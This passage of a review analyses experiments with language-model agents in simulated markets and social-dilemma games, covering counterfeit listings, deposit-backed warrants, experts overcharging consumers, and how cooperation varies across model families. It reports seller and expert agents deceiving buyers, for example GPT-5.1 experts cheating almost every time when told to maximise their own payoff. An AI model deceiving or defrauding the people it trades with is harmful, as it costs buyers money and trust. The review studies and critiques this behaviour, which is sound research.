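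The sellers' words and actions differed most clearly at the end of the game. They knew how many rounds there were, and their written reasoning about counterfeit listings turned more towards deception in rounds eight to ten, but their output hardly changed. In the runs used for the comparison with warrants below, they made an average of between 10 and 13 low-quality units per round from round two to the last, including units they labelled honestly. If all ten sellers had switched fully to low quality in the last round, they would have made 90.

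The first round looks more like exploitation. No buyer could see any ratings in that round, and sellers made about 48 low-quality units, a third of the total for the run. Lei and colleagues attribute this partly to the sellers exploring the market. Some of these units also had honest labels, so the number made does not establish that sellers planned to take advantage of the lack of ratings.

The amount of cheating is uncertain because Lei and colleagues report two different figures for the ratings-only market. They report 45.8 counterfeit units per run in the comparison with warrants, about a third of the 131.6 they report alongside the interviews. They don't explain the difference, and unsold goods can't account for it, since every listed unit sold.

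### A deposit that makes lying costly

In a second version of the market, sellers could warrant a unit as high quality by staking an $8 deposit. A buyer who received low quality could then challenge the claim for $1 and win the deposit. A seller who lied and was successfully challenged would lose $2 (8 − 2 − 8 = −2), while an honest seller would get the deposit back.

If buyers challenge a lie with probability p, a warranted counterfeit earns 6 − 8p on average. Honest high quality earns $4, so honesty pays more per unit when

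6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4.

Lei and colleagues give this threshold, but it doesn't account for counterfeits being cheaper to make. With $18 to spend, a seller can make nine counterfeits, worth 54 − 72p in total, or four high-quality units and one low-quality unit, worth $17 if sold honestly. If deposits do not count towards the $18, honesty pays more only when p is above about 51%. Buyers should easily exceed either threshold, because they know the true quality by then and gain $7 from each successful challenge.

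Introducing warrants reduced counterfeit sales from 45.8 ± 21.5 to 14.0 ± 9.4 per run. With five runs of each version, the drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Honest high-quality sales rose from 216 to 365, sellers' total profit from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain from $776 to $1,485.

The penalty itself does not explain this improvement, because a seller can avoid it by lying without a warrant. In theory, buyers refuse to buy products advertised as high quality without a warrant, which makes such lies unprofitable. The buyers in this study bought everything, so a lie without a warrant still earned $6. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a rational seller would therefore leave off the warrant and lie.

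The published totals also suggest that no seller lost a deposit. Multiplying honest high-quality sales by $4, honest low-quality sales by $1 and counterfeits by $6 gives exactly the reported profit of $1,625.40, with nothing deducted for penalties. The buyers' total matches in the same way. Either the remaining counterfeits had no warrants, buyers did not challenge them, or the totals leave out the deposits.

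The sellers may have become more honest because the warrant rules made them think about honesty. In this version they focused on quality and truthful advertising, whereas in the ratings-only market they reasoned mostly about repairing a damaged reputation. Lei and colleagues see this as a change in how the agents think, not just in what they can get away with. An experiment could test this explanation by keeping the rules but cutting the deposit to $1, so that a challenged lie still earned $5. If counterfeits fell just as much, the description of the warrant would matter more than the money at stake.

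### Less cheating when sellers could communicate

Lei and colleagues also tried to increase cheating by letting sellers communicate and posting a worrying message in their channel. The message announced higher platform fees, a price war, or a large loan payment due in seven days. Counterfeit sales in the ratings-only market were instead about 80% lower, at 7.4, 9.8 and 9.6 per run respectively, compared with 45.8 in the version without these messages.

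This drop is larger than the one that warrants produced, and Lei and colleagues do not explain it. Communication may have helped, since the instructions invited sellers to share their plans and experience, and a seller that announces an honest plan may stick to it. But no runs had communication without the worrying message, so their effects cannot be separated. Sellers also could not communicate in the original runs according to the main text, but could according to an appendix.

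Once sellers could communicate, there were fewer counterfeits for warrants to prevent. Warrants reduced counterfeits to zero under the message about fees and to 1.0 under the message about debt. For the price war, the figures were 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Buyers facing sellers with new names

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) studied whether agents can protect themselves when another agent changes its name. They simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest operator controlled several sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each seller.

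A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the operator's sellers fell below 0.3, the program replaced that seller with a new one that started at 0.8. Because the program made this decision rather than the model, the experiment is not evidence that language models will discard a bad reputation on their own.

Buyers running on Gemini, Claude Sonnet and GPT models avoided most of the fraud. The operator received less than 5% of sales revenue when it controlled three of the 12 sellers, and between 10% and 17% when it controlled nine, far below its 75% share of the sellers. Buyers also became more cautious, making about six bids per round instead of ten.

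Honest sellers kept almost perfect reputations, while the operator's sellers fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues note that buyers did not use this difference systematically. When they instructed Gemini buyers to check whether the price, description and reputation were consistent with each other, the operator's share of revenue fell by about 30% in the market where it controlled half the sellers. Giving new sellers a lower starting reputation might further reduce the benefit of a fresh start, but would also make it harder for honest newcomers to find customers.

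### Experts who know more than their customers

Some sellers know both the quality of what they sell and what the customer needs. A car owner, for example, may not know whether a noise calls for a new part or a minor adjustment. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to simulate such a market with four experts and four consumers over 16 rounds.

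Each consumer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and gained 10 if the expert solved it. A thorough treatment cost the expert 6 and solved both kinds of problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems. Experts set a price for each treatment. They could undertreat by using the cheap treatment on a big problem, or overcharge by billing for the thorough treatment after providing the cheap one. Consumers who stayed away received 1.6.

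In half of these markets, the experts kept the same labels throughout, so consumers could recognise an expert who had failed them. In the other half, the labels changed every round. Erlei and Meub call the fixed labels a reputation mechanism, but each consumer saw only their own history with an expert. The design therefore tests direct reciprocity, unlike Lei and colleagues' market, where ratings were public.

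The table compares the fraud rates of GPT-5.1 experts, in percent, with those of people in an earlier laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The experts received either no goal or one of three goals.

| Experts | Undertreating, anonymous | Undertreating, recognisable | Overcharging, anonymous | Overcharging, recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 64 | 79 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1, no goal | 100 | 87 | 62 | 100 |
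| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2 | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The goal in the prompt affected the experts' behaviour far more than whether consumers could recognise them. Experts told to maximise their own payoff cheated almost every time, whether or not consumers could recognise them, while those told to care about fairness or joint payoff seldom undertreated anyone. Human experts fell between these two groups and cheated somewhat less when consumers could recognise them, even though the game had a known last round.

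Letting consumers recognise experts also had inconsistent effects on income. When experts had no goal, a market's total income over 16 rounds was $322 with recognition and $234 without it. When experts maximised their own payoff, total income was roughly $155 with recognition and $245 without it. Consumers in the markets with recognition then earned $55 in total, about half of the $102 they would have received by staying out of the market.

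Consumers kept returning because they chose mainly by price, which also removed the reward for honesty. In the markets with payoff-maximising experts, competition pushed the price of the thorough treatment down to between 4 and 6, but providing it cost 6, so an expert who treated a big problem properly would at best break even. A good reputation would be worth having only if consumers paid more to experts who had treated them well, and these consumers rarely did.

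### Human buyers and warrants

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) ran a market experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, they report that AI agents deceived buyers and that staked claims limited the deception. According to Lei and colleagues, the sellers were language models that turned to false advertising when only ratings restrained them, and warrants reduced their cheating and raised honest sellers' profits.

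A related working paper by Mehta, Nichols and two co-authors, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), also describes 250 participants and 5,208 rounds, but its sellers were seven scripted bots. One always cheated, for example, and another was honest until the last round. If both papers describe the same experiment, the researchers scripted the sellers' deception, so the results would be evidence about how people respond to dishonest sellers, not about whether language models choose to deceive them.

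The working paper shows what warrants can cost buyers. A high-quality product was worth 14 to a buyer and cost 10 without a warrant or 12 with one, while a buyer cheated without a warrant lost 4. Paying for the warrant was therefore worthwhile on average only if the chance of being cheated without it exceeded 25%. A warrant increased sales by about 0.31 units per listing, and each additional net positive rating increased them by 0.16. Two such ratings would therefore have about the same effect as one warrant. The researchers describe warrants as nearly twice as effective as ratings because they compare a warrant with a single rating.

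Buyers were worse off overall in the market with warrants. They had the same budget but paid 20% more for warranted products, so they bought fewer of them. Some also lost money by challenging true claims. In Lei and colleagues' market, warranted goods cost no more than others, which helps explain why buyers there gained so much.

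## What differences between model families show

In the generational donation game, Claude agents gave more than Gemini and GPT-4o agents, although Claude's own runs varied widely. It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic's models are more cooperative than Google's or OpenAI's. But the experiment compared one model from each company, playing copies of itself in one game. To support a claim about whole families, all of the following must be true:

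- The gap is larger than the variation between runs of the same model.
- It survives changes to the prompt, the language and the game.
- It holds for other versions in the same family.
- It persists when different models play together.
- It reflects how a model tends to treat others, rather than its familiarity with a famous game.

The studies that compare the most models mainly use games between fixed partners, so they measure direct reciprocity. They can still test these premises, because a general inclination to cooperate should appear in those games too.

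### Variation between runs

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds.

Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in games that tested coordination or strategic reasoning. The standard deviation between models, divided by the mean, was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic reasoning, compared with about 0.5 for cooperation, calculated from the published rates.

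A gap of 70 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because Affonso tested large and small models differently. The nine large models played only against fixed programs such as tit for tat, once per program in each game. The 16 small models also played one another, five times per pairing, so they often had partners that rarely cooperated.

Part of the 30-point gap in cooperation between Claude Opus 4.6 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 may come from which partners they met. Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in 50%. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, while Haiku's rates were 68.5% and 5.1%. After the first round, Opus cooperated in 68% of rounds and Haiku in 37%. With the same response rates but partners as cooperative as Opus's, Haiku would have cooperated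 in about 51%. Partners may therefore account for up to 14 points of the gap, though the true share is probably smaller because some of the programs cooperated more with Opus in return for its cooperation.

Repeating a simulation many times does not always measure the relevant variation. Zúñiga Bolívar ran each evolutionary prisoner's dilemma 500 times, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, but every run drew on the same 75 strategies, which the model had written once for each style of prompt. These runs show how those strategies compete. Another batch from the same model might do better or worse, but Zúñiga Bolívar did not generate one to compare.

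A model can also behave the same way in every run without being typical of its family. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared 12 small and mid-sized open models with published data on people, using 9,115 runs of five kinds of game. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard prompt, Qwen3-4B never cooperated in any of its 30 runs and Qwen3-8B always cooperated, although both models belong to the same generation of the same family.

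### Prompts, languages and games

Bin Tareaf also changed one detail of the prompt at a time. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85% to 27% and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40 percentage points. Such large effects were unusual for changes that added no information. These changes shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes of content, such as giving the agent a selfish personality.

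Changing the prompt can also change how the companies' models rank. The table shows the percentage of Zúñiga Bolívar's groups that ended with only cooperative agents after starting with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral ones. The real-world story disguised the game as a scenario such as a trade negotiation. In the last column, each move also had a 10% chance of being reversed.

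| Model | Plain prompt | Real-world story | Self-criticism | Self-criticism, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 48 | 39 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 47 | 47 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 43 | 40 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53 | 45 | 70 | 42 |

Claude ranked first among the models with the story prompt and last with the self-criticism prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini led Claude by 31 points when moves could not go wrong, but by only one point when they could. Prompts mattered even more in groups that started with eight aggressive agents out of 12. With Claude's strategies, aggressive agents took over in 12% of runs under the plain prompt and 59% under the self-criticism prompt. The four models varied much less under the plain prompt, with takeover rates from 12% to 36%.

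Zúñiga Bolívar calls the company that made the model the strongest predictor of the outcome, but the published significance tests don't support this well. With the plain prompt and equal starting numbers, aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the other three models. The only significant differences are between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other three models, one of which is also Google's. Each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, so differences in programming skill may contribute to the results. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges both problems.

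Some models behave differently depending on the language of the prompt. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game in English and Vietnamese. In the public goods game, agents with a cooperative personality contributed up to 29 percentage points more often in English. GPT-4o had the largest gap between languages, while Mistral behaved almost identically in both. A ranking of these models could therefore depend on the language of the test.

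It is less clear which language favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Huynh and colleagues trained a classifier to match each agent's moves to one of four textbook strategies, and applied it to games in five languages. In the main text they associate Vietnamese with more unconditional defection, but in an appendix they associate it with the most unconditional cooperation and English with the most defection. The public goods results also come from only six to ten runs per condition.

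The least cooperative model in one game can be the most cooperative in another. GPT-4o gave the least in the generational donation game, but it was the only one of six models that often cooperated in the single-round games that Tewolde and colleagues ran without reputations or other mechanisms. It cooperated about half the time in most of those games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game, while the others nearly always defected.

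### From one version to the next

Affonso's results include several model versions from each of the three large American companies. The table shows average cooperation rates in percent. Opponents differ between columns, so rates are best compared within a column.

| Company | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 40 | Sonnet 4.5: 69; Sonnet 4.6: 71; Opus 4.5: 70; Opus 4.6: 72 |
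| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8; 2.5 Flash: 29; 3 Flash: 57 | Gemini 3 Pro: 56; 3.1 Pro: 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50; GPT-4.1 Mini: 39; GPT-5 Mini: 6; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15; GPT-5 Nano: 2 | GPT-4.1: 54; GPT-5.3: 23; GPT-5.4: 48 |

Google's Flash models became much more cooperative in newer versions, while OpenAI's Mini models became much less so. Which line appears more cooperative therefore depends on the versions compared. GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but GPT-5 Mini cooperated less than Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend extends to the larger models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.4 cooperated more than GPT-5.3.

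Anthropic's models are the best evidence for a family trait. The four large ones are within 3 points of one another and above every large model from the other two companies. However, they cover only two closely spaced versions, 4.5 and 4.6, and the small Haiku 4.5 does not share the trait, since it cooperated less than GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

Affonso writes that the company that made a model explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning ability or generation, but the table cited for this gives only averages by company. In a rough check using the published rates for the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the company accounts for about 36% of the variance, and whether a model was in the large or the small group accounts for about 38%. These explanations overlap because four of the six Claude models were in the large group, which also had different opponents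 from the small group.

Other families are just as unstable from one version to the next. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. In the evolutionary version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o nearly tied after self-criticism, at 51% and 48%, but their successors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, scored 39% and 70%.

### When different models play together

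A group's cooperation rate depends on how its members respond to one another, so it may not carry over to a group with other members. Affonso's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate this. If y is the share of partners who cooperated in the previous round, the share of Opus agents that cooperate in the next is

0.045 + 0.883y.

Opus always cooperated in round one, so its response rates imply that two copies of it would cooperate about 76% of the time over ten rounds. GPT-5 Nano cooperates only 1% to 2% of the time whatever its partner does. Paired with it, Opus would cooperate in the first round and then about 5% to 7% of the time, for an average of 15%. Affonso did not run this pairing, and the response rates are averages over several games and opponents, so these figures are only rough predictions. Still, they show how an agent following one rule can look highly cooperative or uncooperative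 depending on the population.

Affonso paired the small models with each other. Most of them cooperated with other models about as much as with copies of themselves, or less.

Copies of one model also agree more easily because they share habits. Bin Tareaf tested this with groups of 24 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list of ten. When every agent saw the list in the same order, six models settled on a common name within 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement. When each agent saw the list in its own random order, five of these models took 75 to 129 meetings, but all five still settled on the same name. A standard computer model without such shared preferences needs about 2,000 meetings. Copies of one model might likewise start a donation game with the same idea of what counts as fair, which agents from another company might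 not share.

Generous models may not last long enough in an adapting population to influence the others. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, GPT-4o earned the lowest payoff of the six models because it was willing to cooperate, scoring −0.13 on a scale where universal defection earns 0. When simulated users switched to models that earned more, GPT-4o disappeared from the population. Rankings can also change as the mix of models changes. In a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in an even mix of models and the second-lowest after users had switched.

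There is little direct evidence about reputation in groups that mix models. In Vallinder's donation game, mixed groups scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o alone, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves groups that combine models from several companies to future work.

### Disposition or familiarity

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may reproduce material about the game from its training data. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters but kept the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are easy to recognise. Affonso planned other cover stories but did not run them at scale.

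Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, far above the 10% to 20% typical of people. Affonso suggests that Gemini was building a reputation to exploit, while Claude valued cooperation for its own sake. But defecting in the last round is also the textbook answer, so Gemini may have recalled it. Affonso acknowledges that Claude may simply not have reasoned backwards from the end.

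Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs to separate recall from calculation. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earned a higher payoff than defecting, even in the last round. Three of ten models still defected in that round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if the usual payoffs still applied.

A bargaining game gave a similar result. One player offered the other a share of 100 points. Normally, rejecting the offer leaves both with nothing, but in the altered version the responder got 40 points for rejecting it, so any offer below 40 was worth refusing. Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, used the right cutoff. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the cutoff people use in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points.

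This is good evidence that some small models follow a familiar pattern when the incentives have changed, but it doesn't establish that larger ones do. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each game, and their answers did not predict how they played.

A model that plays like people at first may stop doing so as the game continues. In the first round, eight of 11 models put about half their points into a common pot, close to the human average. By round ten, none was close to the roughly 15% that people contribute. Seven had raised their contributions over time, and only one had lowered them. Allowing punishment increased contributions among people but reduced them in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. A ranking of model families by first-round contributions would not show these changes or the effect of punishment.

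### Chat and reasoning models

Whether a model is a chat or a reasoning model may matter more than which company made it. In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argued in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. Li and Shirado reported a similar pattern that year. If they are right, a company's models could seem to become less cooperative just because the company had switched to reasoning models.

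OpenAI's decline may partly be such a case. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano reason before answering by default, unlike the GPT-4.1 models before them. The steepest drop in the Mini line, from 39% to 6%, coincides with that change, although Affonso lists all of these models as models without thinking.

The best way to test whether reasoning affects cooperation is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Affonso did this with two models and found almost no effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1, a separately trained reasoning model, cooperated somewhat more than the chat model DeepSeek V3, at 36.6% compared with 31.0%. However, the standard versions also wrote out some reasoning before choosing, so these pairs compare more reasoning with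 less and don't show the effect of adding reasoning to a model that used none. When Bin Tareaf asked Qwen3-8B to think step by step instead of answering immediately, its cooperation fell by 99 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues respond to the claim that reasoning models free-ride by arguing that these models follow incentives. On this view, they would defect in a public goods game without reputations but could still cooperate where a good reputation is rewarded. The responses of DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini to the discount factor fit this description well.

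The evidence for reasoning models as a group is weaker, partly because researchers disagree about which models belong in it. Zhu and colleagues include Qwen3-235B-Instruct and Kimi-K2-Instruct among their four reasoning models, although "Instruct" usually refers to models tuned to answer directly. Tewolde and colleagues classify the smaller Qwen3-30B-Instruct as non-reasoning. Zhu and colleagues' two Instruct models also responded to incentives less reliably than their other two models. Removing the Instruct models would strengthen the reply but leave only two models to support it.

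DeepSeek-V3.1 offers a closer comparison, because Zhu and colleagues ran it in both chat and reasoning modes. In both modes, the model gave far more when a good reputation could benefit it, but in chat mode it sometimes gave even when reputation could not help. The model could already distinguish these situations without reasoning, and reasoning seems to have made it do so more precisely.

In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round baseline games, the newer models defected almost every time whether they reasoned or not, which further complicates the original claim. Gemini 3 Flash did so both with and without reasoning. The researchers speculate that companies now train even their chat models on text written by reasoning models. If so, the difference may now be between older and newer models rather than between chat and reasoning models.

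But these models have not become uncooperative in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that defected, but Tewolde and colleagues had told it to maximise its own points in a single round, where defecting earns the most. In Affonso's games, where it met the same partner ten times, it always cooperated in the first round and averaged 69% cooperation overall. Both results fit a model that responds to its instructions and to the prospect of future rounds, although Sonnet 4.5 also cooperated in 32% of final rounds, when it had nothing left to gain from cooperating.

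### The models tested and the models in use

The table lists the models in the main experiments on reputation and when their developers released them.

| Experiment | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Leng and Yuan | GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o | May to June 2024 |
| Lei and colleagues | GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Pires and colleagues | 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2023 to February 2025 |
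| Ren and colleagues | GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 Plus | 2024 to 2025 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-4o Mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | July 2024 to August 2025 |
| Wei and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 | March to August 2025 |
| Jung and colleagues | Five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think | July 2024 to November 2025 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | May 2024 to December 2025 |
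| Chen | 15 OpenAI models up to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 2024 to 2026 |

In December 2026, the leading public models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The best-known ranking, from the generational donation game, covers models that are about two and a half years old. Even the newest models that Tewolde and colleagues tested are a year old. Cooperation rates can change a lot in a year. In Affonso's games, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash, released about a year later, cooperated 57% of the time.

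Chen's experiments used the most recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which are still in general use, and GPT-6 Astra, the direct predecessor of OpenAI's current flagship. But Chen mainly tested direct reciprocity, so the results cannot be used to update the ranking from the donation game. Updating it would require rerunning the game with current models, several prompts and many more than five runs each.
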